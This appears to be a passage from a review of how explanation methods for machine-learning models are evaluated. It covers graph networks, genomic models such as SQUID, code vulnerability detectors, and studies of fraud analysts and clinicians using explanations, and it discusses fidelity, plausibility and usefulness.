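Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026), in *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, tried a different approach. They reasoned that if an explanation contains the true causes of a label, it should help a new network cope with unfamiliar data. They trained a new network with a penalty for being sensitive to nodes that the explanation had marked as unimportant. They then tested it on graphs that differed from the training graphs, for example in molecular weight. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage improvement over a network trained without the explanation:

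$$\mathrm{EGS}=\frac{P_{\text{guided}}-P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}}\times100\%,$$

where $P$ is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class. If guidance raised it from 0.80 to 0.84, the score would be 5%.

The researchers trained 11,200 networks across eight explanation methods, four network designs and four datasets. Guidance from the known answers usually improved results. With one network design, the gains were 3.1% to 10.6% on graphs with planted triangles when the number of planted shapes varied, and 2.7% to 10.4% on molecules tested for mutations when molecular weight varied. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers reported the best result among several shifted test sets.

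The eight explanation methods helped less than the known answers. On the molecules, most gave some improvement, but multiplying the gradient by the input worsened results in two of the four cases. On the triangle graphs, many methods scored exactly zero. These zeros came mostly from a flaw in the procedure, which reduced each method's explanations to one typical shape, often a path of three nodes. Such paths occur almost everywhere in a graph, so every node counted as important and the guidance had no effect. Only plain gradients and the tailored PGExplainer gave clear gains on these graphs, so neither general-purpose nor tailored methods had an advantage there.

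EGS also rewards explanations that mark the real cause of an outcome, which may not be what the original network uses. Suppose that network relies on a shortcut. A faithful explanation marks the shortcut, so the new network learns to depend on it and its accuracy falls on unfamiliar data. An unfaithful explanation that happened to mark the real cause would score higher. EGS is therefore useful to a chemist who wants to know what makes a molecule toxic, but it can mislead an auditor who wants to know what the network does.

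### Why planted features may favour tailored methods

Planted features are simpler than most of what models learn on their own. A house or a benzene ring has a clear boundary, and in most of these datasets the planted feature determines the label without exceptions. Rao and colleagues' scores fell sharply once the right answers became small differences between similar molecules, although this was partly because the networks were weaker. PGExplainer failed after a third shape was added, which suggests that even small changes to an artificial task can matter. Hand-set weights do not solve this problem, because people can write them only for rules they already understand. Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not test transformers, the design behind most language models.

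The choice of planted features can also favour tailored explainers. In most graph datasets the planted feature is a compact, connected shape, which many tailored explainers look for. SubgraphX, for example, considers only connected parts of a graph. Models used in practice may rely on other kinds of features. Longa and colleagues describe a street that is congested because it is the only link between two parts of a city. Highlighting a small group of streets would not show this cause, because it depends on the street's position in the whole road network. A fairer benchmark would include some features like this one alongside the houses and rings.

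## Evidence from measured biology and labelled software flaws

Researchers in genomics and software security can check explanations against facts established without the model, instead of planting features. A laboratory may have measured how much each mutation changes the activity of a stretch of DNA, and a developer's repair shows which lines of a program contained a flaw. An explanation does well if it highlights the DNA letters that affect activity or the lines that contained the flaw.

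These tests use real data, but their results, like the Explanation-Generalization Score, depend on the model as well as the explanation. If a detector relies on a shortcut, such as a variable name common in flawed code, a faithful explanation scores badly.

### How SQUID explains a DNA model

Genomic networks take a DNA sequence as input and predict the result of a laboratory measurement, such as how strongly a protein binds to the DNA. Much of the signal comes from motifs where transcription factors (proteins that turn genes up or down) attach. A common way to explain such a network is in-silico mutagenesis (ISM), which replaces each letter in turn with each of the three alternatives and records how the output changes. A 249-letter sequence takes 747 runs.

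Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models*, argued that the usual attribution methods come from non-biological applications and that knowledge of biology could improve them. Their main complaint was that these methods assume the effects of single letters add up. Their own method, SQUID, treats the network as if it were a laboratory. Biologists often measure thousands of mutated copies of a sequence and fit a statistical model to the results. SQUID does the same with the network's predictions:

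1. Make 100,000 copies of the sequence, changing each letter with a probability of 10%.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Fit a surrogate to the outputs and read its coefficients as attributions.

The surrogate first adds up a score for each letter and then passes the total through a curve:

$$\phi(x)=\theta_0+\sum_{l}\sum_{c}\theta_{l:c}\,x_{l:c},\qquad \hat y=g(\phi).$$

Here $x_{l:c}$ is 1 if the sequence has letter $c$ at position $l$ and 0 otherwise, and the coefficients $\theta_{l:c}$ are the attributions. The curve $g$ combines 50 S-shaped functions. A noise model allows the scatter of the network's outputs around the curve to vary along it.

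The curve matters because the effects of mutations level off. The transcription factor AP-1 binds to the letters TGAGTCA, and in one network almost any two mutations in this site reduced the prediction to near its background level. Suppose the output is 4 for an intact site, 1 after one mutation and 0.2 after two. A linear surrogate can't match both the fall of 3 from the first mutation and the fall of 0.8 from the second. With the curve, each mutation can lower $\phi$ by the same amount while the output levels off. The problem is common because about half of the copies have at least one mutation in any given seven-letter site.

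Users can also add a coefficient for every pair of letters at two different positions. A sequence of 100 letters has 4,950 pairs of positions with 16 letter combinations each, which adds 79,200 coefficients. Seitz and colleagues had computational difficulties with sequences longer than 100 letters.

Like LEMNA, SQUID is domain-tailored but also model-agnostic, because it needs only the network's outputs. Seitz and colleagues describe it as a generalization of LIME.

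### SQUID's fit to the network

One of the LIME versions in the study, called Ridge, is the same as SQUID except that it uses a straight line instead of a curve and assumes constant noise. For a typical sequence, the squared correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the network's outputs on unseen copies was 0.584 for Ridge and 0.862 for SQUID. SQUID also fitted significantly better across 50 sequences. These results are evidence of fidelity because they compare the surrogate with the network, not with biology. The comparison is also cleaner than that of LEMNA with LIME, since the two surrogates differ only in the curve and the noise model.

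It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowledge of biology. Outputs level off in many fields, and HF-LIME used a curved surrogate to reduce LIME's error on ordinary tabular data. Seitz and colleagues did not compare SQUID with a general-purpose curved surrogate. Their result fits the weak form of the claim, since LIME lost fidelity where its linearity assumption failed. But a curved surrogate would probably fix this wherever outputs level off.

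Seitz and colleagues fitted the pairwise surrogates to 50 sequences that each contained two AP-1 sites. These surrogates predicted the network's outputs better than the additive surrogates did, with or without the curve. Harmful mutations within one site had positive interactions, because the first already breaks the site and the second does little more. Mutations in different sites had negative interactions, because an intact site can partly make up for a broken one. The letters within a site therefore behave like the AND model described earlier, and the two sites behave partly like the OR model, a difference that one score per letter could not show.

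However, the sign of an interaction can depend on the surrogate. At a location with three AP-1 sites, the linear pairwise surrogate gave positive interactions between every pair of sites, while the curved one gave both positive and negative interactions. Seitz and colleagues regard the linear result as a distortion caused by levelling off. But it does reflect a real property of the network, whose output falls less when a second site breaks than when the first does. The curved surrogate describes the interactions that remain after allowing for that effect, so users need to know which kind of interaction they are being shown.

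### Consistent motifs and measured mutations

Most of the study's other tests compare SQUID's explanations with expectations about biology. To test consistency, Seitz and colleagues found 50 places in a genome with the same binding site, explained the network's prediction at each one, and measured how far each explanation was from the average of all 50. They did this for nine pairings of a transcription factor with one of three networks. SQUID's explanations varied markedly less than those from ISM, plain gradients, DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP, the methods the networks' developers had used. For AP-1, they also varied less than LIME's.

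This is evidence of plausibility, because biologists expect a protein's motif to look similar wherever it occurs. But a network may respond to the same seven letters differently depending on their neighbours, and a faithful explanation should then vary too. The measure also favours the original form of LIME, which sets most scores to zero and so automatically varies less. Seitz and colleagues corrected for this by setting the same scores to zero in SQUID's explanations.

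In another test, researchers trained a small network for 200 rounds beyond the point where its performance on unseen data peaked. SQUID's explanations changed less over those rounds than those of DeepSHAP, SmoothGrad and plain gradients. The researchers took this as a sign that SQUID ignores meaningless roughness in the network. But the network itself changed during those rounds. If it became rougher around a sequence, an explanation that smooths out that roughness omits part of the network's behaviour.

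The best test of biological accuracy used laboratory measurements of the effects of nearly every single-letter mutation in 15 stretches of human DNA linked to disease. The table gives the average correlation between each method's scores and the measured effects.

| Network | Plain gradient | ISM | Ridge (linear) | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.298 | 0.450 | 0.449 | 0.480 |
| Basenji-32 | 0.273 | 0.358 | 0.370 | 0.404 |
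| ResidualBind-32 | 0.285 | 0.339 | 0.357 | 0.391 |

SQUID did best on all three networks. The curve and noise model account for all of its lead over ISM on Enformer and for most of it on the other two.

This result cannot show that SQUID is more faithful than ISM, because an ISM score is the change in the network's own output after one mutation, and so exactly matches what the network predicts for that mutation. Suppose the network predicts that a mutation lowers activity by 0.2, the laboratory measures a fall of 0.6, and SQUID gives 0.5. SQUID is closer than ISM to the measurement because it departs from the network's prediction. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that their surrogates can be more accurate than the network they imitate, and suggest using them to improve its predictions.

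SQUID may still describe the network better over a wider region, where many letters change at once. The fit to unseen copies supports this, but the laboratory measurements do not test it. Toneyan and Koo (2024) similarly note in *Interpreting cis-regulatory interactions from large-scale deep neural networks* that comparing predictions with experiments shows how well a network generalizes but gives limited insight into how it makes decisions. Their toolkit, CREME, therefore alters the DNA and records how Enformer's predictions change.

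### Shortcuts and laboratory bias in DNA models

In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) benchmarked fidelity and biological accuracy separately. They trained three genomic models to recognize sequences that bind each of five transcription factors. They explained the predictions with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, ISM and the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how a change at one position affects the model's predictions at the others. The methods disagreed widely, and even the two most similar rankings, those of ISM and LIME, had an average correlation of only 0.373.

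Biological accuracy was measured as the overlap between the highest-scoring stretch of each sequence and the known binding site. On one model, the median overlap was above 0.5 for CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif. It was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX and GATA1, and for SP1 and TBP nearly every sequence scored close to zero with all five methods. In the removal tests, Integrated Gradients did best for most proteins. For SP1 and TBP, however, deleting the top-ranked letters barely changed the output, whichever method had ranked them.

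Zhou and colleagues included SP1 and TBP as cases where a model might use a shortcut. SP1 binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and TBP in regions rich in A and T, so a model could do well by checking the overall mix of letters. The negative examples matched the positive ones in length and chromosome, but Zhou and colleagues do not mention matching them by letter content. If a model used this shortcut, the evidence would be spread over the whole sequence. A faithful explanation would miss the binding site, and deleting a few letters would barely change the prediction. The results are consistent with this shortcut, but also with all five explanation methods having failed. Shuffling the letters of each sequence would help distinguish these possibilities, because it destroys the binding site and preserves the mix. If the model still predicted binding, the low overlap would not count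 against the explanations.

Models can also learn the biases of a laboratory method. One method finds accessible DNA by letting an enzyme cut wherever it can reach, but the enzyme prefers certain letters. *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models* (McAnany, Weilert and colleagues, 2026) explains a network trained on such data from fruit flies. The enzyme's preferences dominated the explanation and obscured the weaker effects of three known binding sites. After the researchers trained a separate network to capture these preferences and removed its contribution, only the binding sites stood out. The first explanation would have scored poorly against known biology, although it correctly showed what the uncorrected network was using.

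PISA, the method in the same study, is a good example of tailoring that improves fidelity. It applies the general algorithm DeepSHAP to each position of the network's output instead of the total. A repeated CA pattern lowered the predicted accessibility at its centre and raised it on both sides, so the effects cancelled and the usual total score was close to zero. When McAnany and colleagues replaced the pattern with random letters at 712 places, the predicted dip and the peaks around it flattened while the total stayed about the same. This is evidence about the network because they changed its input and observed its predictions. The tailoring required little biological theory, only the knowledge that the location of an effect matters as well as its size.

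*Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics* (2026) describes SEAM, which goes beyond one score per letter by explaining many mutated copies of a sequence separately and grouping similar explanations. This could reveal cases where a few mutations make the network change from one mechanism to another, a switch that a single SQUID surrogate might average away.

Other researchers have returned to planted features because real DNA rarely comes with a full list of interactions. Jabeen and Ben-Hur (2026), in *A comprehensive evaluation of self-attention for detecting regulatory feature interactions*, made artificial sequences in which pairs of motifs interacted if they were close together, then tried to recover the pairs from a network's attention weights. A penalty that concentrated attention on fewer positions made the recovered pairs more accurate. But the penalty applies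 during training, so it changes the network as well as the explanation, and the improvement may come from either.

Testing fidelity directly is also difficult in genetics. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) compares the straight-line path of Integrated Gradients with its own method, a path through the genomes of real people. A test that resets one genetic variant at a time favours the straight line, because the test and the straight line both treat variants as independent. A test that moves each altered genome to the nearest real one favours the path through real genomes. The paper reports both tests and gives more weight to the first, which is biased against its own method.

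### Finding the flawed line of code

In software security, the outside facts are usually the lines a developer changed to fix a flaw. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, used these lines to test CFExplainer, which they designed for networks that process programs as graphs. It searches for the smallest set of edges whose removal changes the prediction from "vulnerable" to "not vulnerable". They compared it with six other explainers on Big-Vul, a collection of flaws from 348 open-source C and C++ projects. The table gives F1 scores in percent for four kinds of detector.

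| Explainer | Designed for | GCN | GGNN | GIN | GraphConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFExplainer | code graphs | 17.8 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| GNNExplainer | graphs | 17.3 | 18.8 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| GNN-LRP | graphs | 16.5 | 17.8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| DeepLIFT | any neural network | 15.6 | 17.8 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| GradCAM | images | 14.5 | 17.2 | 15.6 | 14.0 |
| PGExplainer | graphs | 13.7 | 17.3 | 13.9 | 15.2 |
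| SubgraphX | graphs | 13.8 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 14.1 |

CFExplainer had the best score on three of the four detectors, but its lead was small. DeepLIFT outscored two of the graph methods on every detector. All the scores are low, partly because repairs are often short. If an explanation covers eight statements and the repair changed one, at most 12.5% of the explanation can be right. The comparison did not include a random selection of statements, so it is unclear how much better than chance these scores are.

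Chu and colleagues also ran a removal test, which measured how often deleting an explanation changed the verdict. CFExplainer did best on all four detectors, but the test suited it because CFExplainer searches for deletions that change the verdict. Although it was built for code, its mathematics contains nothing specific to code and could be applied to molecules. Its designers chose to ask what change would reverse the verdict, a question that suits programmers.

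*Beyond Fidelity* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested ten explainers on seven detectors, using Big-Vul and SARD, a database of test programs with labelled flaws. None of the explainers was specific to code. Five worked on graphs and five on sequences of tokens, the words and symbols of a program. The next table shows the results for one detector, TokenLSTM, on SARD. Fidelity is how much the detector's score fell when the seven highest-ranked tokens were altered, and coverage is the share of tokens in the repaired lines that were among those seven.

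| Explainer | Fidelity | Coverage of repaired lines |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| LIME | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| SHAP | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Random tokens | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Best possible | not given | 0.85 |

Ranking the explainers by coverage nearly reverses their ranking by fidelity. The three explainers with the highest fidelity had the lowest coverage apart from random tokens, and DeepLIFT had the second-highest coverage despite the lowest fidelity. Among the graph explainers, the general-purpose ones did well. GradCAM had the best overall coverage of the lines that trigger a flaw, while the other four graph explainers did worse than random in most cases. On SARD, DeepLIFT had the best coverage of the repaired lines for three of four detectors, and GNN-LRP, a graph-specific method, had the best for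 the fourth.

Cheng and colleagues concluded that fidelity is an unsuitable measure for explanations of flaw detectors. This may be right for a programmer who wants to find the flaw. But if a detector relies on something other than the flaw, we would expect an accurate explanation of it to have high fidelity and low coverage.

They found strong evidence that the detectors relied on something else. They repaired 100 correctly detected flaws from each part of SARD in new ways, using only words that already occurred in the database. The seven detectors recognized 10% to 32% of these repaired programs as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points lower than for the original repairs. The detectors had apparently learned what typical repairs look like rather than what makes code dangerous.

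Labels can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that found label error rates of 20% to 71% in collections of real flaws. A repair may also tidy up unrelated code, and those lines then count as part of the flaw.

### Changing the detector instead of the explainer

Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, changed both the model and the explainer, which makes the paper a good test of whether scores against outside facts depend on the model as well as the explanation. To make detectors more robust, they trained them on programs rewritten in six ways that preserve their meaning, such as renaming variables or turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. Their explainer looks for a small set of statements that is both sufficient and necessary for the detector's verdict. They tested it on 10,000 correctly detected flaws from D2A, a dataset that labels the statements involved in each flaw.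 These are the results for the detector ReVeal, in percent.

| Training of the detector | Explainer | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | P2IM | 31.0 | 46.1 | 28.9 |
| ordinary | Coca | 35.6 | 52.9 | 34.4 |
| robust | GNNExplainer | 23.1 | 47.3 | 17.1 |
| robust | PGExplainer | 26.8 | 51.3 | 21.4 |
| robust | CF-GNNExplainer | 39.1 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| robust | P2IM | 40.6 | 55.7 | 36.3 |
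| robust | Coca | 49.5 | 58.4 | 45.0 |

Precision is the share of highlighted statements that belong to the flaw, and recall is the share of the flaw's statements that the explainer highlights. Overlap is the number of statements that are both highlighted and part of the flaw, divided by the number that are either. P2IM, which is also designed for code, deletes parts of a program until it reaches a minimal snippet that the detector still flags.

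The code explainers beat the three general-purpose graph explainers by 8 to 28 percentage points in overlap, the strongest result for tailoring among the software studies. However, the detector's training mattered at least as much as the choice between two of the explainers, P2IM and Coca. Changing the training raised the overlap of Coca's explanations by 10.6 points, while switching from P2IM to Coca raised overlap by 5.4 points on the ordinary detector and 8.7 on the robust one.

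Cao and colleagues put most of their knowledge of code into the training. Coca's explainer adapts an existing framework for graphs, and its objective would also make sense for other kinds of graph. Cao and colleagues did not run a removal test, so the study doesn't show whether Coca describes the detector more accurately or is just better at finding flaws.

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar experiment on ReVeal. They retrained it on pairs of flawed and repaired functions with the same number of lines, so that the two versions differed mainly in the repaired lines. The detector's accuracy stayed the same on the two kinds of flaw they examined, but GradCAM's coverage of the repaired lines rose from 0.40 to 0.68. Coverage also rose for DeepLIFT and GNN-LRP, from 0.73 to 0.80 for both. It hardly changed for GNNExplainer and fell from 0.65 to 0.50 for PGExplainer.

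This is a partial test of fidelity only if the retrained detector relied more on the repaired lines, and Cheng and colleagues' direct check does not confirm that it did. When they hid those lines, the retrained detector's score fell by 0.154, slightly less than the 0.179 for the original. If the retrained detector did rely more on them, GradCAM and DeepLIFT, which are general, and GNN-LRP, which is specific to graphs, would have passed the test.

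In *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025) use the same comparison to judge the detector. They measure detection alignment, the overlap between the lines that most influenced a detector and the lines that are flawed. In one example, a detector correctly flagged a function with a flaw in line 4, but lines 3 and 5 had influenced it most. They found that harmless lines consistently affected the verdicts across several detectors and datasets.

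This reading assumes that the explanations are faithful, just as the other studies assume that the detector uses the flaw. Pintore and colleagues reduce the risk by using three explainers: attention weights, a transformer version of layer-wise relevance propagation, and Integrated Gradients. Low overlap with all three is better evidence of a shortcut than low overlap with one, although they can share the same fault.

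Programmers who only want to find the flaw may not need an explanation of the detector. *X-LocVul* (2026) audits a system that detects flawed functions and then uses a language model to generate the suspicious lines. The audit checks whether the generated lines occur in the program and whether matching them to real lines helps locate the flaw. Even a perfect system of this kind would reveal little about why the detector flagged the function.

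Outside facts can test fidelity if researchers first check that the model uses them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment, hiding the repaired lines lowered TokenLSTM's score by 0.53 on average, so the detector did use them. Altering the seven tokens that layer-wise relevance propagation ranked highest lowered the score by 0.76, although these covered only 23% of the tokens in the repaired lines. Scoring the explanation by coverage therefore penalized it for identifying tokens that influenced the detector more than the repaired lines did. A fairer test would hide the labelled lines in each program and score explanations only where this changes the detector's verdict and hiding other lines of similar length does not.

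## Evidence from experts using explanations at work

Another way to judge explanations is application-grounded evaluation, in which researchers give professionals the explanations and measure whether their decisions at work improve. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) list four requirements for it in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*: the real task, real data, the people who normally do the work, and a comparison that isolates the effect of the explanation.

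Studies often don't compare experts who see an explanation with experts who see only the model's prediction. Amarasinghe and colleagues give the example of five anaesthetists who judged the risk of low blood oxygen with help from a model and SHAP. They did better with this help than without it, but nobody tested them with the prediction alone, so SHAP may have contributed nothing. Other studies have no human users. *ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) reports that SHAP satisfied users more than LIME did, but a language model played the users, so the ratings are poor evidence about people.

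### Three general-purpose methods in fraud review

Amarasinghe and colleagues worked with a large online retailer that uses a random forest to score each order's risk of fraud from 0 to 1,000. The system approves orders below 500 and declines those above 617. Human analysts review most of the rest and can approve an order, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague. All three analysts available for this work took part.

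They reviewed 500 past orders under each of seven conditions. In one condition they saw only the order's details, and in another they also saw the risk score. Three more conditions added an explanation of the score from LIME, TreeSHAP (a fast version of SHAP for decision trees) or TreeInterpreter, which also works only on trees. All three are general-purpose, since none uses knowledge of fraud. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The last two conditions were placebos that listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the order's timestamp.

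The main measure of correct decisions was percent dollar regret (PDR), the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer. With the values that the researchers chose after consulting the analysts, it is

$$\mathrm{PDR}=\frac{0.8\,V_{\text{declined}}+3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}\times100\%.$$

$V_{\text{declined}}$ is the total value of legitimate orders that the analysts declined, $V_{\text{missed}}$ is the value of fraudulent orders that they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ is the value of all legitimate orders. The 4 stands for the sale plus later purchases worth three times as much. Declining a legitimate order carries a 50% risk of losing the sale and a 10% risk of losing the later purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the order's value. Approving a fraudulent order costs three times its value, because the retailer loses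 the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud.

Suppose 15 of 100 orders are fraudulent and each order is worth $100. Three analysts can then have the same accuracy, 85%, but different PDRs. An analyst who misses 5 frauds and declines 10 legitimate orders has a PDR of 6.8%, one who misses 10 frauds and declines 5 legitimate orders has a PDR of 10%, and one who approves everything has a PDR of 13.2%.

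| What the analysts saw | PDR (%) | Seconds per order | Accuracy (%) | Fraud caught (%) | Escalated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 9.5 | 79.2 | 76.6 | 48.6 | 5.9 |
| Details and score | 8.9 | 51.3 | 82.2 | 49.3 | 2.2 |
| … and TreeSHAP | 9.7 | 67.3 | 81.9 | 38.4 | 3.2 |
| … and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 65.6 | 80.9 | 40.5 | 2.8 |
| … and LIME | 11.6 | 57.7 | 83.2 | 38.7 | 2.6 |
| … and random features | 9.0 | 56.3 | 82.7 | 38.7 | 1.2 |
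| … and irrelevant features | 9.7 | 62.2 | 81.2 | 29.9 | 1.6 |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Neither the explanations nor the placebos significantly improved any measure of correct decisions compared with the score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds per order and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Both differences were significant at the study's lenient threshold of 0.10.

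The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated order. Without it, the analysts took about 38 seconds with the score alone, 48 with TreeSHAP and 49 with random features. They apparently spent extra time reading a list of features even when the list was meaningless. This comparison is imperfect because they saw TreeSHAP first and the placebos last, by which time they may have learned to ignore explanations.

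The study could also have missed moderate effects on fraud detection, though it showed no sign of a benefit. About 75 of the 500 orders in each condition were fraudulent, so the drop from 49% caught with the score alone to around 39% with explanations amounts to seven or eight orders, which is too few to rule out chance.

The analysts thought the explanations helped. In a longer preprint of the same study, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) report that the analysts were sure of their decision for 24% of orders with the score alone and 36% with LIME, although LIME had the highest PDR in the table. The analysts were less confident with the placebo explanations, so they noticed that something was wrong with them, but they did not escalate more orders.

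The paper concludes that researchers should design methods for specific uses instead of general-purpose ones. The suggestion is reasonable, but the experiment did not test a tailored method. An explanation designed for fraud review might have failed too, perhaps because the analysts already got what they needed from the score.

### Why an earlier study reached a different conclusion

The same three analysts had taken part in an earlier experiment at the same retailer. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) found that the score made the analysts faster but lowered their accuracy from 62% to 51%. Adding explanations raised accuracy to between 57% and 60%, so they seemed to recover much of the loss.

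Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues report that it was not. So neither study found a significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the score. The studies conflict more clearly on the score itself, which lowered accuracy in one and raised it in the other.

The later study differed from the earlier one in several ways. It used the real rate of fraud among reviewed orders, 15%, whereas the earlier study selected orders so that half were fraudulent. It also let analysts escalate orders, used more orders per condition and evaluated decisions by PDR. No experiment has tested these changes separately, so their individual effects are uncertain.

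The new measure does not explain the conflict, because the two studies also disagree on accuracy. The difference in fraud rates affects accuracy directly but is not enough to explain the conflict either. Approving every order is right 50% of the time in the earlier sample and 85% of the time in the later one. But if analysts caught fraud and declined legitimate orders at the earlier study's rates in a sample with 15% fraud, their accuracy would be 77% with the details alone and 72% with the score, so the score would still appear harmful.

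A more likely explanation is that the artificial sample changed how well the analysts' habits worked. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that people who expect little fraud do worse when half the orders are fraudulent. Consistent with this, the analysts with the score approved about 77% of orders in the earlier study and 81% in the later one, although fraud was more than three times as common in the earlier sample. Chance may also have contributed, because the earlier study used only 200 orders for each condition without explanations, and the drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08.

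### Tailored explanations in finance, security and medicine

Research with professionals has mostly studied general methods. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations of medical decision aids and found that over 80% used model-agnostic methods applied after training, typically in small studies of clinicians.

In *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity*, Na, Park and colleagues (2026) showed 24 anti-money-laundering professionals two kinds of explanation for flagged cryptocurrency transactions. One was a conventional list of features. The other was tailored to the domain and traced a path through a graph of expert knowledge, from a broad type of suspicious activity to specific signs of it. The professionals rated the paths significantly higher for trustworthiness, usefulness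 and clarity, but the study did not measure whether the paths led to better decisions.

The way the system chooses a path also raises doubts about fidelity. It gives each candidate path $P$ the score

$$\lambda_1\,\mathrm{sim}(\text{transaction},P)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{sim}(\text{related news},P),$$

where sim measures similarity and the two $\lambda$s are weights, and it picks the path with the highest score. The classifier's output does not appear in this formula. Retraining the classifier could reverse its verdict on a transaction and leave the explanation unchanged. The paths may still be useful to an investigator, but the professionals' approval is no evidence that they describe the classifier.

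*Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) did measure performance, comparing two versions of a tool that explains warnings about insecure code. In the older version, a language model was given the warning and a short piece of the program. In the new one, it had to consult the whole project and the rule that had triggered the warning. Each of the 24 participants used both versions. The odds of proposing a correct repair were 2.6 times higher with the new one. For example, if 40% of repairs were correct with the older version, about 63% would be correct with the new one.

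Participants were no better at judging whether a warning was real, and they did not trust the new explanations more. In interviews, they said they relied on their own reading of the code and valued the explanation for taking them to the right place quickly. The result is encouraging for explanations fitted to a user's own project, but the new version also changed the layout, and Johnson and colleagues did not test the changes separately. The warnings also came from a program with fixed rules rather than a learned classifier, so the tool could use a written reason for the warning, whereas the retailer's random forest has no such rule.

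An explanation designed to resemble professional reasoning did not produce a clear benefit in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). The study asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. A model made its own estimate by comparing parts of a scan with parts of scans from its training data, and the explanation showed these comparisons, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like one seen before at 30 weeks. The explanation is probably faithful because it shows the comparisons that the model uses.

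The clinicians' average error was 23.5 days without help, 15.7 days with the model's estimate and 14.3 days with the explanation as well. The last improvement was not significant, and some clinicians did worse with the explanation than without it. Clinicians who found the explanation helpful tended to be the ones whose estimates improved, so their opinions were some guide to performance, unlike in the fraud study. Nicolson and colleagues did not test a general explanation method, so we cannot tell from their result whether the tailored form was better than SHAP or a heatmap.

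Presentation can affect ratings even when the attributions stay the same. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) compared SHAP charts alone, with generic text, and with text written for the context. Laypeople's average ratings rose from 1.55 to 2.64 and then to 3.28. Doctors' ratings were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2, so the context-specific text added little for them. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), members of the public and medical students preferred a simple occlusion method to SHAP, but much of the preference seemed to be for text over charts. Researchers who compare a tailored explanation in sentences with a general one in a bar chart may therefore be measuring the effect of the sentences.

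### Why usefulness is not fidelity

A faithful explanation may not help experts if it tells them what they already know. Suppose a fraud model flags an order because the billing and shipping addresses differ, and the analyst can already see both addresses. An accurate explanation then takes time to read but adds no information. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the model and the analysts in their study were picking up on the same signals.

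An unfaithful explanation can also help. Suppose the model flagged the order because of the time of day, but the explanation wrongly names the age of the account. If the account is new and new accounts are often fraudulent, the explanation may still lead the analyst to the right decision. Usefulness is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for fidelity.

The fraud experiments show that analysts' decisions can reveal little about the fidelity of explanations. In the earlier experiment, on average only 23.5% of the features that LIME listed for an order also appeared in TreeInterpreter's list, and the overlap between SHAP and TreeInterpreter was 53%. Yet the analysts' accuracy did not differ significantly between the three methods. In the later experiment, even random features led to similar decisions, so its results cannot be used to rank the real explanations by fidelity.

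Explanations can also persuade people when they shouldn't. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which misleading explanations led users to trust biased models. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a review, found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in good systems and lowered it in poor ones, but occasionally made them more likely to accept incorrect advice. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, a senior doctor preferred one explanation because it fitted "my ground truth", which is a judgement of plausibility rather than fidelity.

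Usefulness is better evidence of fidelity when the task requires knowledge of the model, such as deciding when to overrule it. Nicolson and colleagues measured how often clinicians relied on the model when its estimate was better than theirs and didn't rely on it when its estimate was worse. The rate was 65.8% without explanations and 69.2% with them, and the difference was not significant. Even a large improvement would have been only indirect evidence of fidelity, because a warning that the scan was blurred might have helped just as much without describing how the model works.

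These studies are better at showing whether an explanation answers the user's question. Because of their theorem, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining that question before choosing a method, and interviews with professionals suggest that attributions often answer a different one. In *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (2026), industrial experts skipped the detailed attributions and looked for the recommended action. They also preferred the less exact "165 bar" to "166.8 bar". The fraud analysts wanted to know how the highlighted features compared with past decisions, which a list of six scores cannot show.

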